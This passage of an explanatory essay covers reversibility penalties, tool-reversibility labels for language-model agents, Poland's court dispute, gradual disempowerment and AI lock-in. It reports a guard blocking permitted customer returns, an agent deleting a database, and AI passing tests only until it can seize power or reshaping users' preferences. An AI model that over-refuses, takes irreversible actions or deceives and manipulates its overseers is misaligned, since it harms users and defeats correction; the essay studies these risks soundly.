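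Designers would not know in advance that λ should be 40. Turner and colleagues suggest that they could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. At λ = 100 the system clears nothing, and as λ falls it clears one plot at a time. People would then approach the best split, (5, 5), from the side where too few plots have been cleared, which they can still correct. They would still have to recognize the best split when they reached it.

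Neither penalty is easy to use outside such small worlds. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and a room with 20 objects that are each either whole or broken has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation avoids the pairs but still needs a good estimate of how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those goals with scores from any set of overseers. Its method raises the penalty's weight after each harm and lowers it after each safe step, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. But this adjustment is another correction loop, and the weight rises only after a loss has occurred, even if that loss is irreversible.

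### Learning to go back

An agent can practise returning to where it started even when it does not know which states it can reach. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train an agent both to do a task and to return to its starting point. Before each action, the agent uses what it has learned about returning to estimate how well it could get back afterwards. If the estimate falls below a threshold, it abandons the action and heads back. In a small grid with traps, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of outside resets the agent needed by 78% without slowing its learning. In a simulated task with a puck that could slide out of reach, the agent matched the usual method's reward with half as many resets.

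Other methods infer reversibility from the order of events. If recordings show vases going from whole to broken and never the other way, a classifier can learn that the change is one-way. Xie and colleagues train their own reversibility classifier and use it to decide when a robot should call for help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies weaknesses in the order-based method, including a fixed time window that misses longer ways back to an earlier state. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, add that neither a cube lying out of reach on the floor nor one resting safely on a table changes appearance from one moment to the next, so the order of events cannot distinguish them.

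Shaik and Venkataraman tested learned resets and other safety methods in simulations where they could make traps larger or harder to escape. The methods failed more often as the traps grew. When the researchers made the same obstacles escapable, none of the reset-free agents ended up stuck, so the obstacles themselves had not caused the failures.

They also built a shield that takes over when the agent seems about to do something it can't undo. In a navigation task with the trap at a quarter of its full setting, 63% of unshielded runs ended in the trap and none of the shielded ones did. At three quarters, 89% of unshielded runs and 88% of shielded ones ended in the trap. A shield with perfect knowledge of the trap always avoided it, but at the three-quarters setting the agent never reached its goal.

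An agent may also recognise a danger too late to prevent it. In a test with a robot arm and a sliding cube, the learned estimator ranked doomed states above recoverable ones with about 98% accuracy. But at one of the harder settings, the cube fell off the table in 95% of runs, with or without the shield, and even with perfect knowledge. The cube was already moving when the test began, and the arm could not reach around to block it.

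### Labels for an agent's tools

Language-model agents act through tools, such as a command that edits a file or sends a payment, and people can label these tools in advance by whether their effects can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) presents one such scheme, called Reversibility Classes. It includes draft labels for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

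| Class | What people can recover after the action | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside has changed | 333 | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore a saved state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
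| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | 115 | Never act without authorization |

Of the 203 tools outside R0, 115 (about 57%) are in R4. This figure counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and the base label reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, so it does not mean that most changes agents make are irreversible. The scheme also puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4. Under that default, the request that deleted PocketOS's database would have waited for a person, provided it went through a channel the scheme covered.

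The labels are uncertain. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. For most of the tools, he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches, so his review was not an independent check. The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, where judgement is hardest, so the match rate of about half is not an estimate of the scheme's overall accuracy.

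The disagreement was greatest for tools in R1, where labels most need to be reliable because the suggested rule lets an agent act first and tell people later. The registry had 31 tools in R1. Sufi agreed about one and rated the other 30 as harder to reverse. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works. In one set of experiments, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague then edited it too. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit removed the mistake, but it also erased the colleague's work in all eight cases with a later edit. A merge that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person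 to sort out.

An agent created a table in a database, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. This would have passed as a perfect recovery in a check that compared only the states before and after. An action that is reversible when the agent takes it can therefore become irreversible once other people build on the result.

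Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so labelling "close tab" as simply reversible or irreversible would be wrong for at least one of these browsers.

### Grading a plan by its weakest step

*POLAR* gives a plan a score between 0 and 1 instead of a class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) write down by hand how each tool's effect could be undone, and the program searches for a sequence of undo steps. An exact inverse usually scores close to 1, a compensating step scores lower because of its cost, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The plan's score is that of its weakest step, so a plan with steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0.81 scores 0.81. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

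The test used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two stronger ones, from 0.53 to 0.45 and from 0.66 to 0.54.

Even the gains may not be due to the scores. For one of the weaker models, a version that recognized no way to undo airline changes, and so blocked nearly all of them, gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version on the same tests. The model often made mistakes, so blocking its actions may have been enough to help it. Reward also does not measure how much harm the blocking prevented, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

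In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) ask what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for, and those for which no acceptable compensation exists. A task's reversibility ratio is the share of its available tools in the first two classes. If an event-planning agent has eight tools and only the two that send invitations and pay deposits fall outside those classes, the ratio is 0.75.

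Their central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a new request conflicts with an email the agent has already sent, the agent must at least send a correction, however well it plans. If the request conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the request. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it makes clear that a better model cannot remove the limit.

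One method finds the earliest action that conflicts with a user's new request, compensates for what followed, and keeps all the work before it. In one test, a user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal. The agent kept eight earlier steps and corrected one. Across 144 runs with each method, this approach scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and wasted 0.78 steps on average, while starting from scratch scored 3.17 and wasted 11.41. An agent that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the change in request.

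The ratio predicted the remaining loss less well. When every tool was reversible, the method scored 0.19 below the agent with advance knowledge. At ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the paper's table of scores implies shortfalls of 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44, although its text gives 0.87 for the last. By the table, whether any tools were hard to undo mattered more than how many were. This may be partly because the ratio counts tools rather than how often the agent uses them. An agent with nine reversible tools and one for payments has a ratio of 0.9 even if it makes a hundred payments.

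### Objections to reversibility rules

All these methods depend on someone's description of the world. If a land-management system records only how many plots are wooded, it cannot distinguish the plot where a rare plant grows from the others. Random auxiliary goals do not solve this, because each goal can assign values only to states that the system represents. An agent that asks a mentor has much the same problem when the mentor has never heard of the plant. Designers still have to include the plant in the system's description of the world, although they have the advantage of not needing to know what it is worth.

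These agents may also need to know which states matter most. Relative reachability weights all states equally by default, though Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding different weights. With equal weights, an agent may keep thousands of furniture arrangements reachable but give up the one state in which the owner's letters survive.

Checking actions one at a time can miss a permanent change that builds up in small steps. In the lake with b = 0.52, people could easily undo each small increase in fertilizer until the one that turned the water murky. A limit on the total increase can prevent this, but someone has to suspect a threshold before setting the limit.

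Asking a person to approve anything doubtful can produce too many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of an older model and counted how often the agent would have stopped to ask. It would have made 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, slightly more than the 1,895 from a simple rule of asking before every change. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a request. The extra checks caught some attacks that the simple rule missed, but only when the researchers treated reading a web page as a possible leak.

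At that rate, an office that gave its agent 200 tasks a day would receive about 315 approval requests. If each took half a minute to judge, someone would spend more than two and a half hours a day on them, nearly always approving. People doing this tend to stop reading carefully, and then the approval step protects very little. Asking less often, for instance only about R4 actions, reduces this work but relies on labels the reviewer often disputed.

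The most basic difficulty is that much useful work is irreversible. POLAR blocked one model from making 150 returns and 103 exchanges for the shop's simulated customers, because the tools had outside effects that the agent could not undo. Customers often have good reason to ask for returns and exchanges. Refusing can also cause a permanent loss, as when an agent will not send an urgent message because it could not take the message back. Option value would justify a larger penalty when people expect to learn something soon than when waiting would teach them nothing, but a fixed β or threshold is the same in both cases.

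Designers can reduce this conflict by changing the agent's tools and the order of its work. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding ways to cancel actions or compensate for them, and leaving irreversible steps until later. A travel-booking agent built this way would compare flights, draft the itinerary and let the traveller read it before paying for anything. The payment would be no easier to reverse, but the traveller could change her mind about most things first. This helps much less when an agent speaks to customers by telephone, because they hear each sentence as soon as the agent says it.

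## Eroded courts, entrenched power and permanent loss of control

An agent that keeps its options open helps only if somebody can later give it a better objective. People correct many of their mistakes through institutions such as courts, regulators and parliaments, which those in power can damage. Poland has spent three years trying to repair its courts. The damage was well known, and the government that took office in December 2023 had promised to undo it, but none of its main repair bills has become law.

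### Poland's courts after 2015

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges, who decide whether the country's laws are constitutional. A dispute over it began in late 2015, just before the right-wing party Law and Justice took office. Szczerbiak (2026) recounts in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* that the outgoing government, led by the liberal-centrist Civic Platform, hurriedly appointed five judges. The new majority refused to recognize any of them and elected five of its own, whom President Andrzej Duda swore in. The Tribunal ruled that three of the first five appointments were lawful, which left room for only two of the new ones, but the government did not accept the ruling.

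Law and Justice then changed how judges are nominated to the other courts. The National Council of the Judiciary proposes candidates and the president appoints them. Fifteen of the council's 25 members are judges. Until 2017 their fellow judges elected them, but a new law gave the choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Wójcik (2025), in *Poland's Rule-of-Law Repair*, estimates that about 2,700 judges, a third of the total, have since gained their posts or promotions through the new council. The government also replaced hundreds of court presidents and vice-presidents, and created new Supreme Court chambers made up entirely of judges the new council had nominated.

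Courts did well at the noticing stage of the correction loop. Poland's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the council was neither impartial nor independent, and the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2021, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026).

### What the new government could and could not undo

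The coalition led by Donald Tusk made the most progress on changes that ministers could make on their own. Its first justice minister dismissed 96 court presidents and 129 vice-presidents after seeking the consent of judges in the courts concerned. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) says that Poland has ended all the disciplinary proceedings it had opened against judges for the content of their rulings. The share of the public rating judicial independence as fairly or very good rose from 24% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. The survey doesn't show why, but the rise suggests that public trust can recover before the laws are restored.

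Changing the laws was much harder. In 2024 parliament passed two acts to reform the Tribunal and one to let judges choose the council's judges again. Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review, and in 2025 it struck down all three. The Tribunal had therefore ruled on its own reform, including an act that would have stopped some of its members from hearing cases.

The coalition had hoped to win the presidency in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won. In February 2026 he vetoed a new bill on the council. The existing law still let the Sejm choose the council's judges, so the Sejm pledged to choose only those whom other judges had picked in a vote. In May it appointed 13 judges on that basis and two whom opposition parties had selected. Most of the council's judges once again have their colleagues' backing, but the law hasn't changed, so a later majority could go back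 to choosing its allies.

Reversing the changes to the courts is harder than making them was, a little like hysteresis in a lake, although the legal rules are the same in both directions. Law and Justice had a majority in the Sejm and a president who would sign its bills. Tusk's coalition has only the majority, and it would need three fifths of the votes to override a veto. The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, was close to the former justice minister and has a term that runs until 2030. A party that loses an election can therefore keep much of its influence over the courts for years.

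### Disputed judges and their rulings

Even a government with enough votes would have to decide what to do with the judges. They joined the courts in different ways, and a draft law from October 2025 treated them differently. The numbers in the table are Wójcik's.

| Group | Number | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Former trainees, court clerks and judicial assistants | About 1,000 | Stay, if a reformed council confirms them |
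| Existing judges whom the new council promoted | About 1,200 | Return to their old posts and reapply |
| Lawyers and prosecutors with no experience as judges | About 400 | Return to their old professions or become court clerks |
| Supreme Court judges | 55 | Lose their posts |

In March 2026, the EU's Court of Justice made a blanket solution harder by holding that an irregular appointment does not by itself prove that a judge lacks independence. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, which is fairer to a young judge who had no other way into the profession, but takes time. A panel that assessed one judge per working day, 250 days a year, would need almost 11 years to assess 2,700 judges.

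Their rulings are an even larger problem. If each of these judges decides 200 cases a year, together they issue 540,000 rulings annually. People have relied on those rulings to remarry, sell houses and start businesses. Cancelling them all would harm people who did nothing wrong, much as deleting the database table in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment destroyed a row that somebody else had added. Leaving them all in place would deny a remedy to people who lost before a judge who was not independent.

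On November 30, 2026, Nawrocki vetoed the government's bill on the judges and their rulings. He argued that it would "divide judges into better and worse" and weaken the president's power to appoint them. The Council of Europe had set a November deadline for Poland to settle the matter. Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026) reported that some judges called the veto a catastrophe that could bring large fines, while others thought it had saved the courts from paralysis.

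### The struggle for the Constitutional Tribunal

The coalition could also change the Tribunal without a new law, by electing judges as seats became vacant. But new judges complete their election by taking an oath to the president, a step that *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes as largely ceremonial. President Nawrocki accepted two of the first six oaths in 2026, and the other four judges took theirs in parliament. *Bitwa o TK. Zmęczenie wojną Święczkowskiego rośnie* (Siedlecka, 2026) reports that another new judge, Maciej Berek, took his oath in October in a way that the Venice Commission had set out in an opinion made public the day before. The Commission is the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

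On October 30, the new judges entered the Tribunal's building while police held back protesters. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she was suspending Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days and taking charge herself. Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026) reports that eight judges met on November 3. A full meeting normally needs ten of the 15 judges, but those present decided that eight was enough. Święczkowski and Nawrocki call the takeover a coup.

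Koncewicz (2026), in *On the Tragic Constitutional Price of Doing Nothing*, defends Korwin-Piotrowska, arguing that her critics apply standards made for normal times. Waiting did cause harm. Korwin-Piotrowska says the Tribunal had not ruled on a single citizen's constitutional complaint in 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026), though she is a party to the dispute and blames Święczkowski. But the takeover is also harmful, because the next majority can cite it when it wants to replace a court's leadership. Szczerbiak warns of "legal dualism", in which people accept or reject a judge's authority according to their politics.

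Nobody in Poland now has the authority, in the eyes of both sides, to settle the dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal. Notes From Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reported on November 19 that the Supreme Court had sided against the government. A year earlier, however, 55 of that court's 94 judges were themselves in the disputed group. On December 4 the eight Tribunal judges still voted to assign pending cases in alphabetical order, as Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) describes.

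None of this is strictly irreversible, since terms of office end, judges retire, and Poland holds a parliamentary election in 2027. But some of the harm will remain even if the courts recover completely. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2023 that an improperly composed panel had issued the Tribunal's 2020 ruling restricting abortion. A later parliament can change that law, but too late for women whose pregnancies it has already affected.

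### Losing the people who make corrections

Poles who want to repair their courts can still vote, publish their arguments and appeal to judges abroad. A different kind of failure kills the people who make corrections or takes away their power to make them. The owner of a broken vase can still stop the robot from breaking another. If nobody has the power to stop the robot, people can still notice the damage, but every stage of the correction loop that requires action fails at once. If nobody is alive, the noticing stage fails too.

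In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to apply the lesson of the first error, and that they therefore have to act before any such disaster has happened.

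A clean record is also weak evidence that the danger is small. Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity each year. Humanity's chance of surviving a century would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, compared with 100% if the technology were perfectly safe. People would therefore learn very little from a century without disaster about which kind of technology they had, and nobody would be left to record a disaster if one happened.

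Bostrom's argument does not rule out learning from smaller mistakes. Engineers can study near misses, test an AI system in simulation and release it to a few users first. These methods help when small failures resemble large ones, but they can mislead when the danger appears only at full scale. For example, an AI system might behave well in every test only because it could not yet seize power from its operators.

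Speed can also reduce the time available for learning. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. They imagine the last century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that institutions that rely on slow trial and error would not learn fast enough.

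### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose the power to make corrections without any sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary competition could cause this even if no AI system ever tries to seize control.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems need people to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. A shop sells coffee to a customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason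 to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence at once by doing the work better or more cheaply. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could compete with people at almost every mental task, including new ones. A company that insisted that people make its decisions would lose business to one that did not. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine might soon take over, so employers would come to depend on machines even sooner.

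Labour's share of income gives a rough measure of the effect on people's bargaining power. Suppose workers are paid what they add to output, and half of them go on strike. If labour's share is 60%, output falls by 30%, which no government can ignore for long. If labour's share is 5%, the same strike cuts output by only 2.5%, and the government can wait it out.

Losses in one area would make losses in another harder to resist. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to voters, and it might also have better tools for watching them and influencing what they want.

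Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on government payments, but control less and less of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. The first would be hard to recognize as a harm because the usual measures of prosperity would be rising. It could also lead to the second, because people who depend on payments they have no power to defend may lose them.

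Every revision in the correction loop needs somebody with enough power to insist on it. If people notice the problem only after they have lost that power, knowing the right objective won't help them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that safeguards such as audits depend on expertise that people may already have lost through disuse. Poland's parliament faced a milder version of this loss of power when it needed the Tribunal's approval to reform the Tribunal.

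The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that people who are less needed will have less influence. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy, although much of its government's income no longer comes from its citizens' work. It had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived, which suggests that people can keep their influence if they secure it early. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army, police and ministries, and no country has yet tested what happens when a government can do without its citizens for this work.

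### How AI could keep a regime in power

Gradual disempowerment describes how people might lose control. Other researchers have asked whether whoever gained control, such as a dictator or a coalition of states, could keep it. Lock-in is a condition in which values, rulers or institutions become so entrenched that people cannot change them later. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do would make lock-in technically possible for millions of years, and plausibly for much longer, though they do not claim that lock-in is likely.

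Their argument addresses the usual reasons institutions change. The first is that founders' intentions are lost as founders die and their successors reinterpret what they wrote. An AI system is digital, so people can store exact copies in many places and use them to repair one another. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between repairs, independently of the others, the chance that most of nine copies become corrupted at once is about one in 80 million. A stored system could also understand its founders' values well enough to apply them to new situations, which a written constitution cannot do. The institution could check later systems against the original to detect drift.

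Exact copying would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If they had left out something people value, all nine copies would leave it out too, and comparing them would reveal no error. The institution would prevent revisions that might have improved its proxy objective.

A ruler now needs soldiers, police officers and officials to enforce orders, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems did this work and were reliably loyal, the ruler could stay in power without anyone else's consent. Current methods for making AI systems loyal are imperfect, but if they failed, power would not necessarily return to the public, since the systems might pursue goals of their own.

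The remaining threat comes from outside, but a regime with no strong rivals does not have to worry about invasion or losing its most able citizens to a better-run neighbour. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such dominance could arise if AI and robots let factories build more factories very quickly, because a country that grew slightly faster than the others might soon be far ahead. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping access to the most advanced AI open to many parties, before this can happen.

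### The record of regimes that fell

Many past rulers expected their regimes to last for centuries, and almost all were wrong. The table gives three examples of what helped end such regimes and the change that would remove each cause.

| Regime | What helped to end it | What could remove that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1945 | Foreign armies defeated it | A world with no strong rivals |
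| Francoist Spain, after 1975 | Franco died, and the successor he had chosen supported democracy | AI systems that preserve a ruler's aims exactly |
| East Germany, 1989 | Security forces in Leipzig held back from a crowd of about 70,000 | Police and soldiers that never refuse an order |

Kulveit and colleagues accept that oppressive systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs, but argue that all of those systems still relied on people. This is a good reason not to take too much comfort from the historical record, but it rules out only the causes of collapse that theorists have thought of. A regime that planned to last a million years would have its own problem with unmentioned attributes, because it could not list everything that might go wrong.

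The lock-in argument is also more detailed about the end state than about how anyone would reach it. Before a ruler has a loyal AI army, people have to build it, pay for it and hand over the weapons. Until then, the ruler depends on engineers, officers and officials who can still refuse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) makes a related criticism of gradual disempowerment and similar scenarios. Jedlička argues that they treat technology as if it developed by its own logic while society merely adjusted. In his reading, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and the people in them slide towards catastrophe with little resistance. Real societies argue about new technologies, form movements for and against them and sometimes go to war over them. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares a new technology to an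 open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on what people do, and that a smooth decline without major conflict is hard to believe. He is less fair in suggesting that gradual scenarios ignore resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organize, and argue that competition and lobbying might weaken this resistance. The disagreement is about whether resistance would be stronger than these pressures. Past technologies offer some support for Jedlička's view, but the people who resisted them also had labour that employers needed.

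Resistance does not guarantee a better result, either. Jedlička expects conflict to lead to many possible outcomes, some of which could be worse than the gradual scenario. A government frightened by unrest might hurry to replace its police with machines, and Jedlička includes lock-in in his list of social mechanisms.

### Lasting a long time and being impossible to change

Writers on lock-in often move between claiming that a regime would last a very long time and claiming that nobody could ever change it. These claims require different evidence.

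If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years and only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about one in 1.4 million. No historical regime has come close to this, so the claim depends entirely on AI changing the causes of collapse.

A regime can also last forever even if it could be overthrown in any century. Suppose its chance of falling is 10% in the first century. If the chance stays at 10% in every later century, the regime is certain to fall eventually. But if the regime becomes more secure, so that the chance halves each century, the probability that it never falls is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%.

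MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a stable worldwide dictatorship would be a grave loss even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. Some definitions of catastrophe exclude this case because they require the destruction of humanity's potential, and a world that could still overthrow its rulers has not lost its potential. MacAskill and Moorhouse's standard is more useful, since people living under such a regime gain little from the theoretical possibility that it might end.

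A regime that lasts a much shorter time can still be permanent for people who live under it. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. If everyone lives to 80, the calculation used for the felled forest implies that about 86% of the people alive at the start of such a regime die before it ends.

These calculations also show why early action matters more in this case than in most. In the example with falling risk, more than half of the total chance of overthrow comes in the first century, while the rulers are still insecure. If people wait two centuries to see whether the regime improves, the chance that it ever falls drops from about 19% to about 5%. Waiting to learn more usually has option value, but here it makes people less likely to be able to act on what they learn.

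## Preferences changed by the systems meant to serve them

The correction loop can also fail when people are still able to object but no longer want to. People judge harm by their preferences, so an AI system that changes those preferences can destroy something they valued and leave them with no complaint. If the household robot broke the vase and then gradually persuaded its owner that she had never liked it, she would report no problem to a reviewer who asked.

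Social media feeds provide the best experimental evidence. A feed's proxy objective is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks. It omits users' political opinions, which the feed may change as a side effect.

### Switching X's feed on and off

In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study.

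Before the study began, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it, and of switching it off for people who had.

| Share of users who | Switching on: stayed chronological / moved to algorithmic | Switching off: stayed algorithmic / moved to chronological |
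|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% / 25.2% | 23.4% / 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% / 40.9% | 41.0% / 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% / 11.7% | 9.8% / 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

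The users' move to the right matters for the correction loop because they had not asked for it, and because turning the algorithm off, the obvious remedy, seemed not to reverse it. The move is not a harm in itself, and a move to the left would raise the same question.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. On a chronological feed, these users would see about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

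The list of followed accounts therefore accumulates, like phosphorus in a lake bed. Turning off the algorithm stops it from adding accounts but doesn't remove those already there. Users can remove accounts whenever they want, though, so the asymmetry only resembles hysteresis.

The asymmetry comes from comparing two groups, because no participant had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again. People on the chronological feed had chosen to leave the default, and they were older and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The study is good evidence that the feed changed opinions, but weaker evidence that the change would last.

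### Experiments in which little changed or the effect faded

Several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that changing users' feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports the same result when researchers reduced reshared content or posts from like-minded sources.

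One explanation is that these feeds never had much influence on politics. Another is that the feeds had already changed people, and the change lasted. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict no change. Developers who tested an AI system for harm by withdrawing it for a few weeks would have the same problem. If they found no change, they might conclude that the system was harmless when its effects were lasting.

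Experiments in which people stop using a platform are a stronger test, but their results conflict. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024) found that people who deactivated their accounts before the vote became hardly any less polarized. Deactivating Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. A 2018 experiment, however, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization. In SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, Gentzkow says the platforms may have helped polarize people in the past even if using them just before the election had little effect.

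Other media effects fade quickly. Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month, and some of their views shifted. News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes?* (2022) reports that two months later these shifts had mostly faded, as most viewers had gone back to Fox.

This result is compatible with the X experiment. The Fox viewers returned to their old sources and their opinions changed back, whereas the X users had followed new accounts that would keep reaching them on either feed. If opinions depend on what people keep watching and reading, a remedy should change the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm.

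*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* provides some direct evidence for that. It describes experiments in which researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. The users' feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. The experiments measured hostility, which the X feed had not changed, so they don't show that unfollowing would restore anyone's earlier views on Ukraine. But they suggest that some effects of a feed are easier to repair by changing which accounts people follow than by changing the algorithm.

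Changing the algorithm may still help in ways that surveys of individuals don't capture. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed consistently made the debate as a whole less segregated. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving hostile posts up or down X's feed did change users' feelings about the other party, but the researchers followed them only until the day after the experiment.

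### A model in which the reward function changes

The ten plots of land included a case in which people's values changed between generations, but the land-management system did nothing to cause it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model systems that do cause such changes. They start from a Markov decision process and add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change both the world and θ, so the same event may score well under one reward function and badly under another.

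In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them and scores each showing at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. If the system leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original state.

Suppose that leaving Bob alone scores 0 and that the system runs for ten steps. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

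- By his initial preferences, the total is 10 × (−100) = −1,000.
- By his current preferences at each step, it is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.
- By his final preferences, it is 10 × 100 = 1,000.

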